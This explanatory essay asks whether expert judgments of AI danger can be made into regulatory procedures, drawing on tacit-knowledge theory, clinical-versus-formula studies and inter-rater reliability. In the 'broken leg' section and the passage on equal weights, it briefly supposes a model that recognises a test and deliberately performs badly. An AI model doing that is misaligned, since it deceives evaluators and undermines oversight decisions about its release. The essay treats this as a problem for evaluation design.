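# Whether Expert Judgments of AI Danger Can Be Turned into Regulatory Procedures

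## What experts judge and what regulators need

Artificial intelligence models, the programs behind chatbots and automated software agents, vary widely in how much harm they could do. A few might help an amateur make a biological weapon, or break into a company's network with no human help. No instrument measures that danger directly, so developers and governments rely on expert judgment, in which a specialist weighs the evidence without a fixed formula and concludes how dangerous a model is. Regulation usually relies on procedures, which are written sequences of steps that set out what an official must look at and what to decide. Whether expert judgments can become procedures is partly a legal question and partly a question about measurement and the nature of skill.

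Suppose a security specialist spends two weeks with an AI model, watches it break into practice networks, and notices how it recovers when an attack fails. The specialist thinks the model is dangerous and can give some reasons, but written down they look weaker than the specialist's conviction. An official must then decide whether to permit the model's release. Another official with the same file should reach the same decision, and a judge must be able to examine it if the developer sues. The specialist may well be right, but the official still needs reasons to state in the decision letter. Officials do face such choices. In June 2026 the US government held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

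### Who judges now, and on what evidence

The people who know a model best usually work for the company that made it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates a chain of claims in ordinary words in its August *Risk Report* (2026). One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely" to have escaped the company's notice. Four narrower claims support it, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Getting from those four to "very unlikely" requires expert judgment about how far the lines of evidence overlap.

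The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find hidden text, and simulated attacks with many steps. The model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and in 3 of 10 attempts it completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network. That network had no active defenders and no security monitoring. Applying the result to a real bank requires an estimate of how much difference defenders would make, which these tests did not measure.

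Harder tests help only until models pass them. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult practice network AISI had built. Once a model passes the hardest test available, its score gives only a minimum for its ability, and testers have to judge the upper limit themselves.

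Outside evaluators are in a similar position. Shortly before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, examined whether it could carry out AI research by itself. A model with that ability might help develop its successors faster than people could check them. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR acknowledged that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects. METR also considered the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. Another evaluator could accept all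 of this evidence and weigh it differently.

The developer, Anthropic, supplied most of the evidence for the successor model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) drew on scores from 212 benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks that measure what a model can do), Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

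Other specialists bring knowledge of a particular field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture alongside METR. A biologist may know which step of a laboratory protocol beginners usually fail at, and so be able to tell whether a model's advice removes a real obstacle or repeats a textbook. Such knowledge is hard to replace with a general test, and it is also the kind specialists find hardest to write down.

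Few of these people have any legal authority. AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Its American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, reflects the fact that companies hold much of the expertise. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a division of labour in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check the claims.

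### What an official has to work with

Officials need to see the evidence for a claim to check it, and they do not always get that access. In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic, with unusually wide access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the material was too commercially sensitive to hand over, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

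Secrecy of this kind is a different obstacle from tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person can exercise but cannot fully put into words. A company can end the secrecy by lifting its redactions. The two obstacles overlap in this case, because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the committee might have disagreed with METR about what it showed even after reading all of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks such disagreement would be healthy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the industry cannot base safety standards on opaque judgment, and that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own views. Publishing reports in this way would make expert judgment easier to criticise, but would not by itself ensure that different officials reach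 the same decision.

Regulators need a legal requirement in words or numbers, which can be a rule or a standard. A rule has content fixed in advance, such as a number that a model must not exceed. A standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable risk", has content that officials and courts work out when they apply it. Legal scholars dispute how much more consistently people apply rules than standards. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example from outside AI. An American energy statute covers "small electric motors" but defines them too loosely to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy supplied a rule that covered motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower is not small. The department won in 2011 because courts then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading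 of an ambiguous statute.

The Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the court, unless Congress has expressly told the agency to define the term. An official who restricts an AI model under a vague statute may therefore have to persuade a judge with no experience testing AI models that the statute allows the restriction.

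The phrase "frontier model" raises the same difficulty as "small electric motor". It means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws define it in different ways. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, contained two definitions of a closely related term. One covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The other, meant to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed one, covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. These operations are usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. The total number used to train a model is its training compute.

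Either definition can serve as a trigger, the condition that brings a legal duty or a safety measure into force. An engineer can count the operations used in training, whereas people have to argue about what counts as a high level of performance at a risky task. But the count is only a proxy for danger, which is hard to measure. According to the Institute for Law & AI paper, training compute stands in for what a model can do, which in turn stands in for the risk.

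Some policymakers want a shared scale of danger before anything else. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, cites nuclear facilities, which regulators sort into hazard categories with safeguards attached to each. It argues that without an equivalent for AI, regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them. Outsiders can check how officials use a scale only if it is public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the US government had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 without releasing it.

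### Reliability and validity

A common scale would still have to be reliable and valid. A procedure is reliable, or consistent, to the degree that repeated or independent applications of it give the same result. It is valid to the degree that its results match the danger it is meant to detect.

A law that flagged every AI model whose name begins with a vowel would be almost perfectly reliable, because any two officials would flag the same models and a court could check their work in a minute. But it would have no validity as a test of danger. It would clear Claude Mythos, GPT-6 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 whatever they can do, and a developer could escape it by choosing another name.

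Validity without reliability is harder to achieve, because when two officials give opposite yes-or-no answers about the same model, one of them is wrong. If they disagree about 20 models in 100, they have made at least 20 errors in 200 decisions, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both officials can be wrong about the same model.

Raw agreement can also mislead. Suppose two reviewers each sort 100 models into "dangerous" and "not dangerous". Each flags 20, and 10 of the flagged models are the same. They agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither flagged, which makes 80%. That sounds respectable until one asks how often they would have agreed by flagging 20 models each at random. Both would flag a given model with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would pass it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance alone produces 68% agreement.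 Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance the reviewers covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The correction for chance matters most when reviewers flag few models, as one would expect if dangerous models are rare. Each of the three pairs of reviewers below agrees on 80 of 100 models.

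| Models each reviewer flags | Models both flag | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

The reviewers in the last row flagged no model in common as dangerous, but their raw agreement is as high as that in any other row. Kappa, however, depends on how common the flagged category is, so values from different collections of models are not directly comparable. It also requires reviewers to reach their verdicts separately. AISI and its American counterpart pooled their expertise to assess Kimi K3, but a joint assessment cannot show whether each would have reached the same view alone.

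Measuring validity is harder still, because it requires an independent record of the danger. Car safety regulators can compare crash test results with injuries on real roads, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. People often check a proposed procedure against expert opinion instead, so a mismatch could mean that either the procedure or the experts are wrong.

### Three questions about any conversion

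Discussions of whether expertise can become regulation tend to conflate three questions: whether experts can put their judgments into words, whether different officials can apply those words with the same results, and whether the results still track danger once officials are applying the words and developers know what the officials are looking for.

A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Anyone can state the vowel law and apply it consistently, but it does not detect danger. The executive order's phrase about high performance at risky tasks is easy to state and close to what people fear, but two careful officials could interpret it differently. Even specialists may be unsure whether a model has crossed a written threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its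 July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold the company had set for itself.

An official who finds "serious risk" too vague may replace it with a number. Colleagues will then agree more often, but their decisions will no longer reflect anything the specialist noticed that the number leaves out.

Three instruments are meant to turn expert judgments into regulatory procedures. A compute threshold takes effect at a stated amount of training compute, and a benchmark trigger takes effect at a stated score on one or more benchmarks. Structured expert elicitation still relies on experts, but uses a fixed protocol to collect and combine numerical estimates from several of them.

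## The argument that expert skill cannot be written down

All three instruments assume that something useful survives when a specialist's judgment becomes a number or a written step. An older argument, from philosophy and the sociology of science, suggests that part of it cannot survive. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. Experts detect danger partly by tacit skill.
2. Nobody can state tacit skill in full.
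3. A procedure contains only what somebody has stated.
4. So a procedure loses part of what experts detect.

The fourth statement could be misleading even if the first three are true. A thermometer detects fever without a nurse's sense of touch, and a procedure might likewise identify the models that worry a specialist without using the specialist's skill. Even if the procedure missed some of what a specialist would notice, it might still work better overall if officials applied it more consistently than specialists apply their judgment.

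### Skill that outruns words

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. Polanyi was arguing against the view that science is a body of fully explicit statements. According to Delaney's *Knowledge, tacit*, he thought this view could not account for discovery.

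In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver follows a rule, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, which is harder to put into a rule. Competent drivers choose a goal and plan for it. Proficient drivers see at once what matters but still have to work out what to do, while experts act without deliberating. On this account, experts who try to state their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, so a regulator who interviewed the best model evaluators would get only rules for novices.

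The Dreyfus brothers relied heavily on descriptions of how skilled performance feels to the performer. Some psychologists who study the same skills think the underlying cues are easier to recover. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposed traditions, Kahneman having spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgment and Klein its successes. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation prompts a memory, which provides the answer. If so, it must be possible in principle to specify the cues, even when the expert doesn't know what they are.

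Researchers have sometimes managed to write down skills that experts could not explain themselves. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. As Kahneman and Klein recount, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used structured interviews about particular incidents to identify a range of cues the nurses relied on. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up project confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

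So people can write down at least some tacit skill, with effort. But the product was a course for nurses, who already know a good deal about newborns, and not a form that a hospital clerk could fill in. Quantity is also a problem. Chess masters draw on an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns, and no official could apply a regulation with that many entries.

### Rules for applying rules

Even a short list of cues needs somebody to apply it, and that person could misread it. Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates the problem in sections 185 to 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that this is going on in the same way. The teacher could add a rule about what "the same way" means, but the pupil could misread that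 one too. If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, every rule would need another rule to interpret it, without end.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned this into a sceptical problem. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke could find no fact about the person that made it true that they had meant addition all along, and so should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. He read Wittgenstein as answering that a community counts people as adding when their answers agree with everyone else's. Many scholars think Kripke misread the text, because Wittgenstein also wrote in section 201 that there is a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which shows in what people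 do.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins finds the same difficulty in school algebra. Someone who can solve an equation knows that *x* usually means the same in chalk as in print, and on any day of the week, but that a capital X may mean something else. Anyone who tried to write out all such conventions would end up listing every past use of *x*, and the list would still not show how to interpret the next one.

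This argument is too broad to help a regulator, because it applies to a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as well as to "unreasonable risk". Somebody can always ask what counts as an operation. Yet engineers with similar training will usually agree far more closely about a count than officials will about what is unreasonable, and the regress does not explain why. Kripke and his critics both ultimately appeal to shared practice. A regulator can test whether a group of officials shares a practice by having them judge the same files separately and calculating kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

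### A laser and a crystal

Collins went on to study whether written instructions are enough for working scientists. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, after keeping the design secret for two years. Other laboratories tried to build their own, and Collins interviewed the people involved. The laser made a good test because it was small and fairly cheap, and it was easy to tell whether it worked. Somebody who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days. But no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded needed visits or close contact with people who already had a working laser, and even the originators did not know exactly which of their steps made it work.

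This is evidence only about the documents those laboratories had, and better ones might have helped more. By 1974 two or three firms were selling versions of the laser, so a buyer could use one without knowing how to build it.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) describes a case that took much longer. For about 20 years a Moscow team had reported values of up to 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> for the quality factor of sapphire, which measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. Nobody in the West could get above about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup>. A group from Glasgow began exchanging visits with the Russians in 1998 and measured a value above 10<sup>8</sup> in June 1999. One of its members soon did so again at Stanford with no Russian present.

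Much of what the Glasgow group learned was mundane. They hung the crystal on a much shorter thread. They made exploratory runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. They also learned not to trust a result just because it had come out the same all morning, and kept varying the set-up for days. These lessons are easy to write down now that people know they matter.

Collins defines tacit knowledge as something that passes between scientists through personal contact but "cannot be, or has not been" set out in words. The claim that nobody can fully state tacit skill depends on the "cannot be" part of this definition. If the skill merely has not been written down yet, a regulator could pay someone to try.

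### What a model evaluator might know

Collins divides the knowledge that passes between laboratories into five kinds. A specialist who evaluates AI models plausibly has some of each, though the parallels below are only analogies.

"Concealed knowledge" consists of tricks that people keep to themselves or that journals have no room for. Some of METR's redacted evidence is concealed knowledge, and evaluators also have reason to keep test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. "Mismatched salience" arises when experts do not realise what others need to hear, and those others do not know what to ask. An evaluator may take for granted how many attempts a model had at a task and which software tools it could use, while an official reads only the score. "Ostensive knowledge" has to be conveyed by pointing to something. For example, it may be easier to show a colleague the place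 in a transcript where a model changes its approach after a failed attack than to describe what is striking about it.

"Unrecognised knowledge" involves a habit that neither party knows is important. An evaluator might always reword a task before concluding that a model cannot do it, and never think to mention this in a report. The last kind, "uncognizable knowledge", is what people use when they do something without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. A reader who senses that a model's answer is evasive may be using something like it.

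Only the last kind is nearly impossible to state, and Collins found no sign that any of it passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. An experienced evaluator and a technically trained official may be in the same position. If so, most of what the evaluator knows and the official doesn't can become routine. Contact reveals hidden details, better theory explains habits that nobody had noticed, and sometimes a manufacturer builds the whole skill into a device.

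But this takes time. Collins notes that a developing science always has experiments its practitioners do not yet fully understand. The sapphire technique took two decades to spread, whereas AI models beat AISI's hardest practice network in its first round. Evaluators would need a different network by the time they had worked out which of their habits mattered on that one.

Personal contact also gave the Glasgow group a trust in the Russian result that written lessons could not. They believed it after a few days in Moscow and kept believing it through months of failed attempts, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. Their trust turned out to be justified. But an official cannot cite such trust in a decision letter, and a judge cannot spend a week in the laboratory to acquire it.

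### Experts against formulas

This would matter little if a formula could match an expert's accuracy without the expert's skill. Psychologists have been testing that possibility since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the information informally, and mechanical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines it. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

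Grove and colleagues (2000) later compared formulas with clinicians' judgment across 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The formulas were still often wrong.

Statisticians usually build such formulas from cases whose outcomes they know. An AI regulator has no such record of catastrophes, so the more relevant experiment is one in which the formula came from the experts' verdicts alone. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, on the basis of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings. He built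 a model of each clinician as follows:

1. Take the clinician's ratings and the patients' 11 scores, and leave out the diagnoses.
2. Use regression to find the 11 weights whose weighted sum comes closest to the clinician's ratings.
3. Apply those weights to each patient's scores, so that identical scores always produce an identical rating.
4. Compare both sets of ratings, the clinician's and the model's, with the diagnoses.

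The clinicians' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models' predictions averaged 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. The gain was small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. When Goldberg fitted each model to a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, 79% of the models were still more accurate than their clinicians.

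A regression fitted to a clinician's ratings can outperform the clinician. The clinician has a strategy for weighing the scores but departs from it when tired, bored or distracted. Those lapses have no steady relationship to the scores, so the regression largely averages them out and keeps the strategy. Suppose the strategy alone would correlate 0.50 with the truth, and the clinician's ratings correlate 0.80 with the strategy, the rest being random error. The ratings will then correlate 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 with the truth, while a formula that recovers the strategy will reach 0.50 without any new information about the patients.

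But clinicians may also notice patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a score that matters only when another is high. Goldberg's equations allow for both effects:

accuracy of the model = G × R<sub>e</sub>

accuracy of the clinician = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

R<sub>e</sub> measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and G measures how closely the clinician's weighted sum agrees with that best one. R<sub>s</sub> measures how closely the clinician's ratings follow a weighted sum. C measures whether the part of the clinician's judgment that the weights do not capture corresponds to anything real in the patients.

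Across all 861 patients, the averages were G = 0.68, R<sub>e</sub> = 0.46, R<sub>s</sub> = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. For the clinician, the first term is 0.24 and the second is 0.05, for a total of 0.29 (slightly above the measured 0.28, because the inputs are averages). As the argument from tacit skill predicts, the clinicians detected something that the formula lost. This added about 0.05 to their accuracy, but departing from their own weights reduced it by about 0.07.

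Clinicians sometimes outperform the models fitted to them. In one of the seven groups of patients, the average clinician beat the average model by 0.07. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also produced a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model. Modelling that average brought no improvement because the averaging had already removed most of the noise. This is one reason to use a fixed protocol to combine several experts' judgments. Neither averaging nor modelling removes a mistake that the experts share, such as giving too much weight to the same misleading score.

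### Choosing what to look at

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes examined how much of the expert's skill such a model preserves by comparing models of judges with cruder formulas. For each of five studies, he and a colleague, Corrigan, had generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against the outcome. They also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table shows the correlation of each method's predictions with the true values.

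| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
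| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the models of judges, and equal weights did better in every study. The models' accuracy therefore did not come from a finely tuned sense of how much each variable should count. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant variables but poor at combining them. He cites a study by Einhorn (1972) in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

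This division of labour settled a public dispute in Denver. In 1974 the police wanted to adopt hollow-point bullets, and opponents argued that these caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to defend particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman instead had policymakers name the criteria they cared about, which were stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts rated every bullet on each criterion, and the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the existing one and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it. Expert judgment was still essential, but the experts answered narrower questions.

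An AI regulator could copy the approach by asking evaluators to rate specific features of a model and combining the ratings with a formula. However, most of the evidence concerns cases where the judge and the formula received the same ready-made numbers. Goldberg's clinicians saw 11 scores, whereas an evaluator who spends two weeks with a model starts with thousands of pages of transcripts, and someone has to decide what in them to count. Even small choices about how to code the data can matter. Libby (1976) found that 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than models of their own judgments, 74% correct against 72%. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios used in the models, the models did better than the officers.

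### Whether anyone can learn to recognise AI danger

These studies also had a correct answer to compare with. Where there isn't one, the best available guide to an expert's accuracy may be how the expert acquired the skill. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. Kahneman and Klein name two. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to have a stable connection with later events, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses largely meet both conditions, but long-term political forecasters do not, and the experts Philip Tetlock studied forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

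Confidence does not show that the conditions for reliable judgment hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure afterwards. The weight given to a security specialist's conviction that a model is dangerous should depend on the specialist's experience with similar cases, not on how strong the conviction is.

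Expertise can also cover one part of a job and not another. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Model evaluation probably divides in a similar way. An evaluator who predicts that a model will break into a practice network can soon check by running the test, then try again with another network, but gets almost no feedback on a prediction that releasing the model would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose an evaluator clears 20 models, each of which has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that nothing happens is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, and if nothing does, the evaluator will probably conclude that all 20 decisions were sound.

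Feedback can even mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had a remarkable record of predicting typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected the people he predicted would fall ill. An AI evaluator has the reverse problem, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if it leads a developer to add safeguards and no harm follows.

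The environment may not be regular either. Buildings burn in much the same way from one decade to the next, but AI models change within months. A sign that a model is dangerous, such as clumsy attempts to cover up a mistake, might disappear in that time because newer models cover up their mistakes better.

Regulators would struggle to replace expert judgment with a formula for predicting AI catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein agree that formulas outperform people when cues are weak, but they say that building one requires, among other things, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and a low likelihood that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. Predictions of AI catastrophe fall short on all three.

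A regression on experts' verdicts doesn't need outcome data, but it still needs enough cases. Dawes says fitted weights do better than equal ones only when there are 15 or 20 cases for each variable. METR had 212 benchmark scores for Claude Mythos 5.1. By that standard, fitting a weight to each score would require expert verdicts on 3,180 to 4,240 models.

Equal weights don't have to be fitted to data, but they work well only if each variable supports the same conclusion whatever the values of the others. That may not hold for AI, because a low rate of misbehaviour in tests normally counts in a model's favour but counts for much less if the model can tell when it is being tested.

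In Goldberg's equations, the same weaknesses reduce the accuracy of both the expert and the formula. If cues have no stable connection with danger, R<sub>e</sub> is close to zero. If evaluators have had no chance to learn which cues matter, G is likely to be low. The formula's accuracy is G × R<sub>e</sub>, so it falls towards zero in either case, however consistently officials apply the formula. C can add to the expert's accuracy, but there is little reason to expect it to add much without feedback. Both the expert and the formula are more reliable on a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a given kind of network.

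### The broken leg

Although Meehl was confident in formulas, he described a case in which a person should overrule one. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema this evening, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare, so the colleague is right to ignore its prediction.

Something similar could easily happen with AI. Suppose a procedure clears a model on its test scores, but an evaluator reading the transcripts finds that the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. An official would be wrong to follow the procedure and clear the model.

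But experts tend to see broken legs too often. Goldberg had also developed a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis that did better than any of the 29 clinicians, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.39 for the best clinician. Dawes reports that a hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula and then dropped it because it made obvious errors. The evidence suggested that clinicians would make more errors, though theirs may be harder to spot.

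If a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time, reversing its answer helps only in cases where it is wrong more than half the time, so an expert has to find cases where its error rate is more than two and a half times its average. This threshold is lower when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If clearing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, an evaluator should overrule a clearance whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%.

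A regulator would struggle to check whether evaluators were meeting either bar. Anyone can see a plaster cast and predict that its wearer will probably stay home, but an evaluator's impression that a model was holding back may be hard for others to confirm. If the model stays unreleased, no outcome will show whether the override was right. The regulator could at least require the evaluator to record the passage that prompted the override, so that a second evaluator could judge it independently.

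## Whether precise rules are applied more consistently than broad standards

A regulator who cannot check when evaluators are right to overrule a formula may prefer to give them less discretion. The usual legal advice is then to write a more precise rule. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts the philosopher Frederick Schauer's contrast between "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely". Two police officers with working radar will nearly always agree on a car's speed, but they may disagree about what is safe.

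Precision can make a rule fit its purpose poorly. In Schauer's terms, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is overinclusive because it prohibits some safe driving, and underinclusive because it permits some dangerous driving. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Problems With Rules* (1995) that people can also exploit this poor fit by obeying the letter of a rule while doing the harm it was meant to prevent.

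Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treats the choice mainly as a question of cost. Legislators write a rule once, but officials and courts may have to work out what a standard requires in every case, so rules save more where similar cases come up often. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so on cost alone the argument for rules is weaker for AI than for a common offense like speeding. Kaplow also objects that people who call rules a poor fit tend to compare a simple rule with a complicated standard. A rule with enough exceptions could fit its purpose just as well, if officials could apply them consistently.

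Hardly anyone has measured whether regulators apply precise rules more consistently than broad standards. A research paper that the UK government published in 2018 found limited empirical work comparing goal-based and rule-based regulation, and noted that real regimes usually mix the two. Agencies have a reason to avoid such studies, because defence lawyers could use evidence that inspectors disagree.

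### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

The best-known comparison contradicts the usual advice that precise rules are applied more consistently than broad standards. In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards, which required, for example, that staff respect residents' dignity and that homes provide a "homelike environment". American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most checked over a thousand once state regulations were included. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit that they first thought inspectors could not possibly rate the Australian standards reliably.

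They tested this in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three people inspected each home as usual, while an independent rater, an experienced nurse, inspected it without discussing the standards with them. The team and the rater each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before comparing ratings. Their total scores for the homes had a reliability coefficient of 0.93 before they conferred and 0.96 afterwards. Even on the homelike environment, their ratings before conferring matched in 88% of homes.

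Three American studies had sent two teams to the same homes and counted how many of the violations they cited were the same.

| Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Overlap in citations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in Wisconsin | About 30 days apart | 8% of all citations |
| 13 in New York and Massachusetts | At the same time | 58% of all citations |
| 21 in Tennessee | One day apart | 25% of the first team's citations |

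These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian figures, which measure agreement differently. If two reviewers each flag 20 of 100 AI models, with 10 in common, they agree on 80 of the 100 models (80% raw agreement), but both flag only 10 of the 30 models that either of them flags (33%). The timing of the visits also matters. The highest American figure comes from the study in which both teams visited together, as in Australia.

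The difference in measures probably does not explain the whole gap, because the Australian raters agreed about as often on bad ratings as on good ones. American professionals could evidently agree about the quality of a home too, when they had few things to rate. Researchers in Wisconsin gave five two-person teams a list of 11 criteria and sent them to nine homes, where their ratings had an average reliability of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this list correlated at only 0.12 with the number of violations that government inspectors cited.

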